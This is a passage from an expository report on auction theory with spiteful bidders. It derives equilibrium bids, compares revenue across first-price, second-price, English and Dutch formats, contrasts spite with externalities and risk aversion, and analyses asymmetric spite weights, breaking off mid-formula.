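# Spiteful bidding: auctions and markets among agents who gain from their rivals' losses

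## Auctions, private values and what it means for a bidder to be spiteful

Spiteful bidding is bidding by someone who gains when a rival does badly. Standard auction theory assumes that bidders care only about their own surplus, which for the winner is what the item is worth to them minus the price they pay. A bidder who loses and pays nothing has a surplus of zero, whatever the winner pays. When bidders are spiteful, several of the theory's best-known results fail, including the advice to bid what the item is worth.

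Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, illustrate spiteful bidding with two bidders and one item. The item is worth 5 to bidder A and 10 to bidder B. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. If each bids its own value, B wins, pays 5 and has a surplus of 5. Suppose each unit of B's surplus reduces A's utility by a tenth of a unit. A's utility is then -0.5. If A bids 8 instead, B still wins but pays 8, so B's surplus falls to 2 and A's utility rises to -0.2. A pays nothing in either case because it loses the auction, and its higher bid transfers 3 units from B to the seller.

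### Four auction formats and the selfish benchmark

The sale between A and B is a second-price sealed-bid auction, also known as a Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey. It is one of four formats that early auction theory compared. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, describes all four. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Governments often award public contracts and mining leases this way. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. The Aalsmeer flower auction in the Netherlands sells around 20 million flowers a day this way. In an English auction, the bids rise in the open until nobody will go higher. Theorists usually picture this as a clock showing a rising price,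 with each bidder holding down a button and releasing it to drop out. The sale ends when the second-to-last bidder lets go.

A bidder's best strategy also depends on what it knows. Under private values, each bidder knows what the item is worth to itself, and learning the others' values would not change that valuation. This is nearly true of a collector buying a painting to look at, but not of an oil company bidding for an unexplored tract, because a competitor's geological survey would change the company's estimate of how much oil there is. Vickrey's 1961 model also assumes that the values are statistically independent and come from the same probability distribution, and that bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff. Nearly all the theory of spiteful bidding starts from this model and changes only the bidder's objective.

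Since a bidder's best bid may depend on what the others do, theorists look for an equilibrium. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each bidder follows a rule that turns its value into a bid, and no bidder could gain on average by changing its own rule, given its beliefs about the others' values. In a first-price auction, a lower bid leaves the bidder more surplus if it wins but makes winning less likely. Suppose there are two selfish bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one of them always bids half its value. The other, with value v, wins with a bid of b whenever its rival's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. Its expected surplus is (v − b) × 2b, which is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best reply to a rival who does the same, so it is an equilibrium for both bidders to follow this rule. The same reasoning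 applies to the Dutch auction, where each bidder chooses the price at which to stop the clock.

In a second-price auction, a selfish bidder needs no beliefs about its rivals. Its bid determines only whether it wins, because the price is the highest competing bid. Bidding below its value can only lose it a profitable purchase. Bidding above its value changes the result only when the highest competing bid lies between its value and its bid, and then it wins at a loss. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the rivals do. In an English auction with private values, the equivalent strategy is to stay in until the price reaches one's value.

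Vickrey showed that, under his assumptions, first-price and second-price auctions earn the seller the same amount on average. In the example with values between 0 and 1, the higher of the two values averages 2/3, and a first-price seller receives half of it, or 1/3. A second-price seller receives the lower value, which also averages 1/3. This result is called the revenue-equivalence theorem. In 1981 Roger Myerson extended it to any efficient auction (one in which the item goes to the bidder who values it most) with risk-neutral and symmetric bidders, so long as a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to pay nothing. When the bidders' values come from different distributions, as the Academy notes, either format can earn more, and the first-price auction can give the item to a bidder who doesn't value it most.

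### The spite weight

The usual way to model spite adds one number to the selfish bidder's objective. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, write a bidder's utility in this form, as do Sharma and Sandholm:

- v − p, if the bidder wins at price p an item worth v to it;
- −α(w − p), if a rival to whom the item is worth w wins it at price p.

The spite weight α is the utility a bidder loses for each unit of a rival's surplus, when each unit of the bidder's own surplus adds 1. A selfish bidder has α = 0, and A in the opening example has α = 0.1. Sharma and Sandholm keep α between 0 and 1, which rules out bidders who care more about a rival's surplus than about their own.

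The argument for truthful bidding depends on the loser not caring what the winner pays, but a loser with any positive α does care. Still, bidding above its own value is risky for A if it doesn't know B's value. If the item were worth 7 to B and B bid 7, A would win with its bid of 8 and pay 7 for something worth 5 to it.

Morgan and colleagues work out how a bidder should trade this risk against the harm it can do. They assume two bidders, values spread evenly between 0 and 1, α = 1, and a rival who bids truthfully. If the spiteful bidder raises its bid slightly above b, the rival pays slightly more whenever the rival's value is higher than b, which has probability 1 − b. But the spiteful bidder also now wins when the rival's value is almost exactly b, and loses b − v each time. At b = v this loss is zero while the benefit is still positive, so the bidder gains by bidding slightly above its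 own value. The benefit and the loss balance at b = (v + 1)/2, so a bidder with value 0.4 should bid 0.7. Averaged over all values, the bidder's utility rises from 0 under truthful bidding to 1/12.

Economists call such behaviour overbidding, which means bidding above the selfish, risk-neutral equilibrium bid. In a second-price auction, this means bidding above one's value. This calculation assumes a naive rival, though, and in a full equilibrium both bidders must be able to adjust. Morgan and colleagues also checked whether the direction of the effect depends on their simple weighted formula. They argue that for two bidders and any smooth utility that falls as the rival's surplus rises, a little spite raises bids in first-price, second-price and English auctions.

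### Two notations for the same preference

Part of the literature, including Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2005), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, divides a fixed total weight between gaining and harming. Vetsikas and Jennings (2007), in *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions*, give both versions and the link between them. In the divided version a bidder maximises

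(1 − a) × own profit − a × rivals' total profit.

Dividing by 1 − a leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged and gives own profit minus α times the rivals' profit, where α = a/(1 − a). When one item is for sale and losers pay nothing, only the winner has any profit, so for a losing bidder the rivals' total profit is the winner's surplus.

The conversion is easy to overlook because Vetsikas and Jennings use the letter α for what appears here as a. Setting a = 1/2 puts equal weight on both terms and corresponds to α = 1. Similarly, a = 1/3 corresponds to α = 0.5, and a = 0.9 to α = 9. At a = 1, the bidder ignores its own profit and cares only about harming others. No finite α expresses this pure malice. Everything below uses α.

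With two players, a bidder with α = 1 maximises its own payoff minus the other's. This relative-payoff objective suits a contest that only the better performer wins. With more players, the equivalent weight is smaller. Vetsikas and Jennings give the example of the Trading Agent Competition, a tournament for automated trading programs, in which an entrant wants to beat the average opponent rather than all opponents combined. With N entrants, that gives α = 1/(N − 1), or 0.2 when there are six.

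### Preferences that resemble weighted spite

In some other models, the loser also cares about what happens to the winner, and some of these models predict quite different bids. The table applies four of them to the opening sale, in which B wins and A, the loser, can raise the price from 5 to 8. The weights of 0.1 and the harm of 3 are illustrative.

| What A cares about after losing | A's utility if B pays 5 | A's utility if B pays 8 |
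|---|---|---|
| B's surplus, with weight 0.1 (weighted spite) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Own surplus, with B's surplus only as a tie-breaker (lexicographic spite) | 0 | 0, but A prefers this outcome |
| The price B pays, with weight 0.1 (financial externality) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B's owning the item, a fixed harm of 3 (allocative externality) | −3 | −3 |

A bidder with lexicographic spite maximises its own payoff first and harms rivals only when doing so doesn't reduce that payoff. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) assumes this preference. The second-price auction fails the paper's test for spite-proof rules, because a loser who can see the winning bid would always rather have bid just below it. The test evaluates each bid as if all values were known. If A were unsure of B's value, a bid above 5 would carry some risk of winning at a loss. A lexicographic bidder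 would not accept even a tiny risk of this to hurt B, whereas a bidder with weighted spite would. Lexicographic spite is therefore the milder assumption, and it matters most when bidders know they will lose or will keep what they have already won.

The financial externality is the case most easily confused with spite, because either way the loser wants the winner to pay more. *Auctions with Financial Externalities* (Maasland and Onderstal, 2002) gives a loser a utility of φ times the winner's payment, where φ is a fixed positive weight. A spiteful loser's utility is −α(w − p), which equals αp − αw. The αp term is a financial externality. The −αw term makes losing worse the more the winner values the item. Maasland and Onderstal's model has no such term, so its losers gain whenever the winner pays anything.

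This reverses the prediction for first-price auctions. Suppose a bidder and its rival both value the item at 10. A spiteful bidder is indifferent between winning and letting the rival win at a price of 10, where neither would have any surplus. A bidder with φ = 0.1 is indifferent where 10 − b = 0.1b, at a price of about 9.09, and prefers to lose at any higher price. Maasland and Onderstal accordingly find that stronger financial externalities lower first-price bids and the seller's expected revenue, whereas spite raises the bids. They find an ambiguous effect in second-price auctions, because the benefit of losing lowers bids while the chance to raise the winner's price increases them.

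Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, study a harm that does not depend on the price. Their opening example is the nuclear arsenal Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. Other states had reason to fear a particular buyer, and a high price would not have reassured them. In their business example, one of several competing firms obtains a patented cost-cutting process, and each of the others loses the difference between its profit before and after. The size of the loss depends on who buys and who suffers. A bidder in this position gains nothing by making a rival pay more, but it will pay extra to keep the rival from getting the item. If the item is worth 5 to A, and B's owning it would reduce A's profit by 3, A will bid up to 8, which can look exactly like spiteful overbidding in a record of bids.

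### Ill will and commercial advantage

The literature gives two reasons why a bidder might have a positive α. The first is ill will, or envy. Morgan and colleagues quote the nineteenth-century art expert Edmond Bonnaffé, who counted among collectors' passions "the desire to stop other people owning anything". Strictly, this desire is closer to an allocative externality than to a dislike of the winner's surplus. The second reason is commercial. Morgan and colleagues also quote Ralph Cassady's 1960s survey of auctions, which advised buyers to ignore the excitement of the room but allowed that one might bid "in order to force a competitor to pay a higher price". Brandt and colleagues have in mind closed markets, where a competitor's loss today is likely to be one's own gain later.

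Telecommunications companies are the standard commercial example, because they bid against each other for spectrum and then compete for the same customers. According to Maasland and Onderstal, an expensive licence could weaken its buyer by lowering its share price and so inviting a takeover, by leaving it less money for later auctions, or by causing it to cut investment. Aradhye and colleagues report that in Israel's 5G auction of August 2020, Cellcom had to pay 30% more than Pelephone for an inferior bundle. Cellcom's chief executive afterwards tweeted, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us", and a court rejected the company's appeal against the auction's design. The tweet is weak evidence of what Cellcom's rivals intended, because it is a complaint from the company that overpaid.

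The model does not distinguish the two motives, because α measures only how fast a bidder's utility falls as a rival's surplus grows. Suppose one bidder resents each euro of a rival's surplus as much as losing ten cents of its own, and another expects each euro of a rival's surplus to cost it ten cents in future sales. Both have α = 0.1, so they maximise the same expression and, with the same values and beliefs, submit the same bids. Morgan and colleagues therefore leave open whether spite comes from envy or from "a shrewd calculation".

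Evidence from outside the auction can sometimes help distinguish a commercial motive from envy. A commercial motive should disappear when the rival is a stranger whom the bidder will never meet in any market, but envy might not. A firm that loses money by forcing up a competitor's price may also earn it back later, whereas an envious bidder who accidentally wins at a loss has no later profit to offset it. This is one reason to ask whether envious bidders could survive among competitors who care only about profit. The formula also describes envy better than it describes the commercial motive. When the damage comes from the cash a rival has spent, as in most of Maasland and Onderstal's examples, a weight on the price describes the motive better than a weight on surplus, and in a first-price auction the two weights move bids in opposite directions.

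## Equilibrium bids when all bidders are equally spiteful

A bidder with α = 1 should bid (v + 1)/2 against a truthful rival in a second-price auction, but an equally spiteful rival would overbid too. Morgan and colleagues therefore look for a symmetric equilibrium, a bidding rule that is each bidder's best reply when all the others use it. They assume that every bidder has the same α, that everyone knows this, and that each bidder knows only its own value. Most of the examples below use two bidders, values evenly spread between 0 and 1, and α = 1.

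### First-price auctions

Suppose the rival follows a rule β, so that with value w it bids β(w), and higher values lead to higher bids. A bidder with value v must choose a bid b. Let x be the value at which the rival would bid exactly b. The bidder wins when the rival's value is below x, which happens with probability x, and it then keeps v − b. When the rival's value w is above x, the rival wins and keeps w − β(w), which costs the bidder α times that amount in utility. The bidder therefore maximises

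U(b) = (v − b)x − α ∫ₓ¹ (w − β(w)) dw.

Consider what happens if the bidder raises b slightly. It pays more whenever it wins, which costs it x per unit of extra bid. In return, it now beats a rival whose value is just above x. The chance of meeting such a rival, per unit of extra bid, is 1/β′(x), where β′ is the slope of the rival's rule, because a flatter rule packs more rivals into the same range of bids. Beating this rival gives the bidder v − b. It also deprives the rival of a surplus of x − b, which is worth α(x − b) to the bidder. At the best bid the cost equals the benefit:

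x = [(v − b) + α(x − b)] / β′(x).

This is the first-order condition. In a symmetric equilibrium the bidder uses the same rule as its rival, so b = β(v) and x = v. Substituting these gives a differential equation for the rule:

vβ′(v) = (1 + α)(v − β(v)).

To solve it, move the β(v) term to the left and multiply both sides by v^α. The left side is then the derivative of v^(1+α) β(v), and integrating gives

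v^(1+α) β(v) = [(1 + α)/(2 + α)] v^(2+α) + C.

The constant C has to be zero. Otherwise, after dividing by v^(1+α), the bid would head towards plus or minus infinity as the value approached zero. With this boundary condition, the solution is

β(v) = [(1 + α)/(2 + α)] v.

Selfish bidders bid v/2, as before, and bidders with α = 1 bid 2v/3.

A first-order condition only guarantees that a bidder can't gain from small changes in its bid. Morgan and colleagues rule out gains from large changes by considering a bidder with value v that bids as if its value were y. Its expected utility rises with y when y is below v and falls when y is above v. In the two-bidder example, bidding as if its value were y lowers the bidder's expected utility by (v − y)²/2. The same argument applies to the second-price auction.

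With n bidders, (n − 1)(1 + α) takes the place of 1 + α in the differential equation, and the equilibrium bid becomes

β(v) = v(1 − 1/(n + α(n − 1))).

Since the number of rivals and the spite weight enter only through the product (n − 1)(1 + α), spite has the same effect on first-price bids as extra competition. Two bidders with α = 1 bid exactly as selfish bidders would in an auction with three. For values that are not evenly spread, let F(t) be the probability that a value is below t, and write k for the product. The general rule is

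β(v) = v − ∫₀ᵛ F(t)^k dt / F(v)^k,

and the bid increases with k. The same bids apply to the Dutch auction.

With α = 1, the overbid is 2v/3 − v/2 = v/6, so it grows with the bidder's value. Spite gives a first-price bidder a reason to take the item from a rival it can narrowly outbid. That rival's value is close to the bidder's own, so under selfish bidding the rival would have made a profit of about v/2. Winning the item denies the rival about 0.05 if the bidder's value is 0.1, and about 0.45 if it is 0.9.

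### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, a bidder who wins pays β(w), and one who loses determines the price its rival pays, so the objective becomes

U(b) = ∫₀ˣ (v − β(w)) dw − α ∫ₓ¹ (w − b) dw.

Raising b now costs the bidder nothing on the sales it was already winning. Whenever the rival wins, which has probability 1 − x, the rival pays more, and this is worth α(1 − x) per unit of extra bid. The risk again comes from rivals with values just above x, whom the bidder now beats at a price of b. If bids exceed values, such a win hurts the bidder in two ways. It pays more than the item is worth to it, and it spares the rival from doing the same. Setting b = β(v) and x = v, the benefit and the cost balance when

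α(1 − v)β′(v) = (1 + α)(β(v) − v).

The boundary condition now comes from the highest value instead of the lowest. A bidder with v = 1 has no chance of losing to a rival with a higher value, so it has no price to raise and bids exactly 1. Every solution of the equation is a straight line plus a term C/(1 − v)^((1+α)/α), which grows without limit as v approaches 1 unless C = 0. What remains is the line

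β(v) = ((1 + α)v + α)/(1 + 2α).

With α = 1, this is (2v + 1)/3. A bidder who values the item at 0 bids 1/3, and one who values it at 0.4 bids 0.6, less than the 0.7 it would bid against a truthful rival. The bid is lower because winning at a price above one's own value is worse when the rival overbids. Against a truthful rival, the bidder loses only the amount it overpays, because the rival would have had no surplus at that price. An overbidding rival would have made a loss, so the bidder also gives up the pleasure or advantage of that loss.

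The overbid is (1 − v)/3, so it shrinks as the bidder's value v rises, the reverse of the first-price pattern. The lower a bidder's value, the more likely it is to lose and have its bid determine the price. A winner's own bid has no effect on what anyone pays.

Brandt and colleagues, who derive equilibria for the same two formats, call it surprising that the second-price rule doesn't depend on the number of bidders. A slightly higher bid changes the outcome in only two situations. It raises the price when exactly one rival has a higher value, and it wins the item when the bidder is almost tied with its strongest rival. Both situations require the remaining n − 2 rivals to have lower values, so the number of bidders affects both probabilities through the same factor, (n − 1)v^(n−2) in the uniform case. Adding bidders therefore scales the expected gain and loss from a higher bid equally, which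 leaves the best bid unchanged.

For other distributions of values, the second-price rule is

β(v) = v + ∫ᵥ¹ (1 − F(t))^m dt / (1 − F(v))^m, with m = (1 + α)/α.

### English auctions

In an English auction with two spiteful bidders, each stays in until the price reaches the bid it would have submitted in a sealed-bid second-price auction. As the price rises, each learns that the other's value isn't low. This doesn't change when either drops out, because it increases the chance of making the rival pay more and the risk of winning by accident in the same proportion.

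With three or more bidders, ascending and second-price auctions differ. A bidder who drops out of an ascending auction while at least two others remain does not affect the final price, because the auction continues without them. Morgan and colleagues show that there is an equilibrium in which bidders drop out at their own values until two remain. The last two then stay in past their values, up to what they would bid in a second-price auction.

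Suppose α = 1 and three bidders have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The weakest bidder leaves at 0.2. The middle bidder, as one of the last two, stays until the price reaches (2 × 0.5 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, and the strongest bidder pays that price. In a sealed second-price auction the three bids would be about 0.47, 0.67 and 0.87, and the price would be the same. The weakest bidder would not harm the winner by staying longer. If it were still active at 0.5, the middle bidder would leave at its own value. The price would then be above 0.47, the weakest bidder's limit when only two remain, so it would leave at once and the winner would pay about 0.5 instead of 0.67.

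The two formats therefore earn the same revenue, but the English auction should show less overbidding because only the last two bidders overbid. The prediction of less overbidding depends on which equilibrium bidders play. Morgan and colleagues note that there are infinitely many others, in which the prices where early bidders drop out can follow any increasing function of their values that doesn't exceed the final two bidders' limits. The theory is therefore also consistent with early bidders staying in past their values.

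### What spite costs the bidders

In all four formats, every bidder uses the same bidding rule and higher values lead to higher bids, so the bidder who values the item most still wins. With two bidders, the winner's value averages 2/3 and the loser's 1/3, whatever α is. Spite changes only how much of the 2/3 goes to the seller.

Selfish bidders pay the seller 1/3 on average and make a joint profit of 1/3. When α = 1, the winner of a first-price auction pays two-thirds of the higher value, for an average price of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and a joint profit of 2/9. In a second-price auction with the same α, the price is the loser's bid, which averages (2 × 1/3 + 1)/3 = 5/9, and the joint profit is 1/9. Spite therefore reduces the bidders' joint profit by a third in the first-price auction and by two-thirds in the second-price auction.

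In a first-price auction, no winner pays more than its value, since every bid is below the bidder's value. In a second-price auction with α = 1, the winner pays more than its value in a third of all sales. On a graph with the winner's value on the horizontal axis and the loser's on the vertical axis, the possible sales fill the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and all are equally likely. The price equals the winner's value along the straight line from (1/3, 0) to (1, 1), and the winner overpays in the sales above that line. Those sales form a triangle with the same height as the full one but a base of 1/3 instead of 1, so it has a third of the area. For any other α, the base and hence the proportion are α/(1 + 2α).

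Such a winner can regret a bid that was right when it was made. If the winner's value is 0.3 and the loser's is 0.2, the loser bids about 0.47 and the winner loses about 0.17. The winner would have preferred to let the rival win at that price. But when it bid, it didn't know the rival's value was so low, and against most higher values its bid would have raised the price the rival paid.

With two bidders and α = 1, one bidder's utility is always the exact negative of the other's, so by symmetry each expects a utility of zero in any of these auctions. Spiteful bidding therefore doesn't lower their expected utility, although they take home less money. With a smaller α, it lowers both. At α = 0.1, each bidder has an expected utility of 0.125 in the second-price equilibrium, compared with 0.15 if both bid truthfully. Truthful bidding is not an equilibrium because each bidder would do better to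 overbid against a truthful rival.

### Which format earns the seller more

The revenue-equivalence theorem fails here because a bidder's utility depends on what its rival pays, and bidders have more control over that in some auction formats than in others. In a first-price auction, a bidder who raises its bid pays the increase whenever it wins, whereas in a second-price auction the rival often pays it. The table applies Morgan and colleagues' formulas for uniformly distributed values to two bidders and adds the proportion of winners who overpay.

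| α | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | Difference | Second-price sales above the winner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.389 | 0.040 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.111 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 40% |
| 9 | 0.606 | 0.649 | 0.043 | 47% |

As the spite parameter α rises from 0, revenue initially grows four times as fast in the second-price auction as in the first-price auction.

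Morgan and colleagues prove that English and second-price auctions earn the same revenue, and that both earn more than first-price and Dutch auctions, for any number of bidders, any smooth distribution of values, and α up to 1. Brandt and colleagues find that second-price auctions earn more than first-price auctions whenever bidders are spiteful but still care at least a little about their own profit, which in this report's notation means any positive, finite α. Tang and Sandholm (2012), in *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders*, later derived a new revenue-equivalence theorem for spiteful bidders and used it to give a short proof of the ranking for two bidders with uniform values.

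Revenue equivalence returns when bidders are purely malicious, caring only about harming others, as Brandt and colleagues also show. The formulas above approach this case as α grows without limit. First-price bids then approach v, which is why Brandt and colleagues describe first-price bidders as becoming more truthful as they become more spiteful. Second-price bids approach (v + 1)/2. With two bidders, average revenue in either format approaches 2/3, which is the winner's average value for the item. Every winner pays exactly its value in the first-price auction, while winners overpay half the time in the second-price auction.

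Morgan and colleagues make a mistake about the size of the difference between the formats. For uniform values they derive it as

α / [(n + α(n − 1))(1 + 2α)],

and they describe it as a decreasing function of both n and α. They are right about n. But the difference is zero when α = 0 and positive for every α above zero, so it must rise at first. Dividing the top and bottom by α gives a denominator of n/α + (3n − 1) + 2(n − 1)α, which is smallest when α = √(n/(2(n − 1))). The difference between the formats is largest at that point. With two bidders the peak is at α = 1, so the difference grows over the whole range from selfish bidders to those with a relative-payoff objective. With three bidders it peaks at about 0.87, and with very many at about 0.71. The error doesn't affect the ranking, but it would mislead a seller who thought that the choice of format mattered less as bidders became more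 spiteful.

### What happens when bidders know each other's values

Brandt and colleagues also find that disclosing the bidders' values lowers revenue in second-price auctions and raises it in first-price auctions. For example, suppose α = 1 and the values are 0.4 and 0.6. If neither bidder knows the other's value, the first-price winner pays 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 and the second-price winner pays (2 × 0.4 + 1)/3 = 0.6.

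Now suppose both values are public. At a price of p, the weaker bidder gets 0.4 − p from winning and −(0.6 − p) from losing. These are equal at p = 0.5, where the stronger bidder is also indifferent. Both would rather lose at any higher price and win at any lower one, so the item sells for 0.5 in either format. The price is halfway between the two values, so it averages 1/2 over all possible pairs. Disclosure raises first-price revenue from 4/9 to 1/2 and lowers second-price revenue from 5/9 to 1/2.

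In the second-price auction, the stronger bidder protects itself by bidding 0.5, less than its value. If the weaker bidder bid above 0.5, it would win at a loss. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* also predicts, in its own model of known values, that the weaker bidder overbids and the stronger one underbids in response.

When α is below 1, the price is no longer unique. Sharma and Sandholm return to their bidders with values of 5 and 10 and α = 0.1, this time in a first-price auction where each knows the other's value. The weaker bidder prefers to lose at any price above about 5.5, and the stronger one prefers to win at any price below about 9.5. Every price in between is an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on which bidder can convince the other that it won't change its bid. In an English auction, the weaker bidder can safely push the price up to 9.5, while in a Dutch auction, the stronger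 one can wait until the price falls to 5.5.

The effect of disclosure on revenue depends on which equilibrium the bidders play. With α = 0.1 and uniform values, the lowest equilibrium price averages 0.364, which lies between the two formats' revenues without disclosure, 0.349 and 0.389, as Brandt and colleagues' result implies. The highest equilibrium price averages 0.636, so disclosure would raise revenue in both formats if bidders played that equilibrium.

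### Spite and risk aversion in first-price auctions

Risk aversion may also explain first-price bids above the selfish, risk-neutral level, and economists used this explanation long before they considered spite. A risk-averse bidder prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, so it accepts a smaller surplus if it wins in return for a better chance of winning. The usual model gives a bidder utility t^ρ from a surplus of t, where ρ = 1 means risk neutrality and a lower ρ means more risk aversion.

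A selfish bidder with this utility maximises (v − b)^ρ × x in the two-bidder first-price auction. Repeating the earlier steps leads to

vβ′(v) = (1/ρ)(v − β(v)).

This is the equation for spiteful bidders with 1/ρ in place of 1 + α, and the boundary condition is the same. If ρ = 1/(1 + α), the two kinds of bidder therefore submit identical bids at every value. Morgan and colleagues prove this for any number of bidders and any distribution of values. For example, a spiteful bidder with α = 1 and a selfish bidder whose utility is the square root of its surplus both bid 2v/3. A researcher could not tell them apart from any number of first-price bids, even knowing every bidder's value.

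The two theories make different predictions elsewhere. In a second-price auction a risk-averse, selfish bidder still bids its value, because truthful bidding is the best strategy whatever its attitude to risk. With ρ = 1/2, the seller earns 4/9 from a first-price auction and 1/3 from a second-price auction, whereas spiteful bidders with α = 1 would pay 4/9 and 5/9. Risk aversion therefore reverses the revenue ranking. Morgan and colleagues suggest two further tests:

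- Spite should make the same people overbid in both formats, while risk aversion implies no such correlation.
- Overbidding in first-price auctions should diminish when people know that their opponents are machines, if spite is the cause, but risk aversion should affect their bids just as much.

Auctions in which losers also pay are another way to distinguish between the theories. *Spite vs. risk* reports one such experiment and finds spite the more convincing explanation.

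A third explanation is that people enjoy winning. This would add a fixed amount to the value of the item and so raise bids by the same amount at every value. Spite would instead cause an overbid that grows with value in first-price auctions and shrinks with it in second-price auctions. Enjoyment of winning would also, oddly, lead first-price bidders with very low values to bid more than the item is worth to them.

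The ambiguity affects anyone who estimates values from bids, such as an economist advising a seller on a reserve price (the lowest price the seller will accept). Suppose two bidders with α = 1 each bid 2v/3, but the economist assumes that they are selfish and risk-neutral and so bid half their values. The economist would double each bid to get 4v/3, which overstates every value by a third, and could therefore recommend too high a reserve price.

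### Several items and the limits of the model

Vetsikas and Jennings extend the theory to the sale of m identical items to bidders who each want one. They compare two rules under which all winners pay the same price. Under the first, winners pay the highest losing bid, as in a second-price auction, and equilibrium bids are the same as for one item, regardless of the number of items or bidders. Under the second, winners pay the lowest winning bid, which for a single item is the first-price auction.

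Under the lowest-winning-bid rule, spiteful bidders can bid above their values, which never happens in a first-price auction for one item. If the winner whose bid sets the price raises that bid by 1, it pays 1 more, but so does each of the other m − 1 winners, and their losses are worth α(m − 1) to it. The two effects cancel when α = 1/(m − 1). Bidders bid their values at this α, less at a lower α, and more at a higher one. The threshold is 1 for two items and 0.25 for five.

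Vetsikas and Jennings conjecture from numerical calculations that the revenue ranking reverses at the same threshold. The highest-losing-bid rule earns more below the threshold, and the lowest-winning-bid rule earns more above it. They leave the proof to later work. With two items, uniform values and α = 1, the price averages (N − 1)/(N + 1) under either rule, where N is the number of bidders, so the two revenues are equal, as the conjecture implies.

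They also ask whether a bidder should buy an extra item it has no use for, just to keep it from a rival. If the others follow the equilibrium rule, this doesn't benefit the bidder on average, because it pays for the item while a rival saves the price. It can benefit the bidder if the others bid too low, for instance because they mistakenly bid as if everyone were selfish. *The spite motive in third price auctions* extends the theory to auctions in which the winner pays the third-highest bid.

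All these results assume private values. Morgan and colleagues leave open the effects of spite when bidders are unsure of an item's worth and would learn from one another's information, as oil companies would. They also leave out reserve prices. The exact form of spite seems to matter less. If the formula uses the surplus of one representative rival instead of the winner's, bidders still overbid and second-price auctions still earn more than first-price ones.

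The most restrictive assumption is that all bidders are equally spiteful. The allocation is efficient only because they all use the same bidding rule, so the bidder with the highest value always bids the most. Sharma and Sandholm show that if two bidders have different spite weights, the item can go to the one who values it less, and the first-price auction can earn more than the second-price auction.

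## When one bidder is more spiteful than another: misallocation and lost profit

When bidders' spite weights differ, the more spiteful bidder can outbid a rival who values the item more. The difference between their values is then lost, and no payment between the bidders and the seller can restore it.

### One spiteful bidder and one selfish bidder

The simplest case is a second-price auction with two bidders, values evenly spread between 0 and 1, and only one spiteful bidder. The selfish bidder bids its value, whatever its rival does. The spiteful bidder therefore faces the truthful rival that Morgan and colleagues considered, but its α need not be 1. With a value of v, its gain from a slightly higher bid, α(1 − b), equals its loss, b − v, at

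b = (v + α)/(1 + α).

Each bidder's rule is a best reply to the other's, so this is an equilibrium.

With α = 1, the spiteful bidder bids (v + 1)/2. If the item is worth 0.4 to it and 0.6 to its rival, it bids 0.7, wins, pays 0.6 and loses 0.2. If both bidders had been selfish, the rival would have bought the item for 0.4 and made a profit of 0.2.

The spiteful bidder wins despite having the lower value whenever the rival's value w lies between v and (v + 1)/2. That interval is (1 − v)/2 wide, which averages 1/4 over all v, so this happens a quarter of the time. Each such sale wastes w − v, which on average is half the width of the interval. For a given v, the expected waste is therefore the width times half the width, or (1 − v)²/8. Since (1 − v)² averages 1/3, the total value created by the auction falls by 1/24, from 2/3 to 5/8.

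The seller gains in two ways. When the spiteful bidder wrongly wins, it pays w, whereas the selfish bidder would have paid v. This adds 1/24 to average revenue, the same amount as the waste. When the selfish bidder wins, which happens with probability (1 − v)/2, it pays (1 − v)/2 more than v. This adds (1 − v)²/4 to expected revenue for a given v, and 1/12 on average. Revenue therefore rises by 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8, from 1/3 to 11/24.

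Two selfish bidders would each make an average profit of 1/6. The spiteful bidder loses w − v whenever it wins an item its rival values more, which reduces its average profit by 1/24, to 1/8. The selfish bidder misses purchases that would have earned it 1/24 and pays an extra 1/12 for the items it still buys, so its profit falls to 1/24, a third of the spiteful bidder's.

The same steps give the results for other weights.

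| Spite weight of the spiteful bidder | Lower-value bidder wins | Spiteful bidder's profit | Selfish bidder's profit | Revenue | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.165 | 0.138 | 0.362 | 0.665 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.148 | 0.074 | 0.426 | 0.648 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.042 | 0.458 | 0.625 |

A slightly spiteful bidder gives up very little profit. It loses α²/(6(1 + α)²), while its rival loses (2α + α²)/(6(1 + α)²), which is (2 + α)/α times as much. For each unit the spiteful bidder loses, the rival loses 3 when α = 1 and 21 when α = 0.1. A slight overbid changes who wins only when the two values are close, so the spiteful bidder rarely pays more than the item is worth to it, and loses little when it does. But the overbid raises the price in every sale that the rival still wins.

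The spiteful bidder's sacrifice of profit depends on its rival being selfish. Against a rival with α = 1, a bidder earns 1/18 if it is known to have α = 1 too, compared with 1/24 if it is selfish, because the rival bids less aggressively against a spiteful bidder.

### Expressed spite

Sharma and Sandholm tried to solve the general case, in which both bidders may be spiteful but to different degrees. They kept the assumption of uniform values and looked for bids that are straight-line functions of value, as they are when bidders are equally spiteful. Their solution uses the same bidding formulas but replaces each bidder's true spite weight with what they call its expressed spite. For bidder A facing bidder B, this is

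e_A = α_A(1 − α_B)/(1 − α_A).

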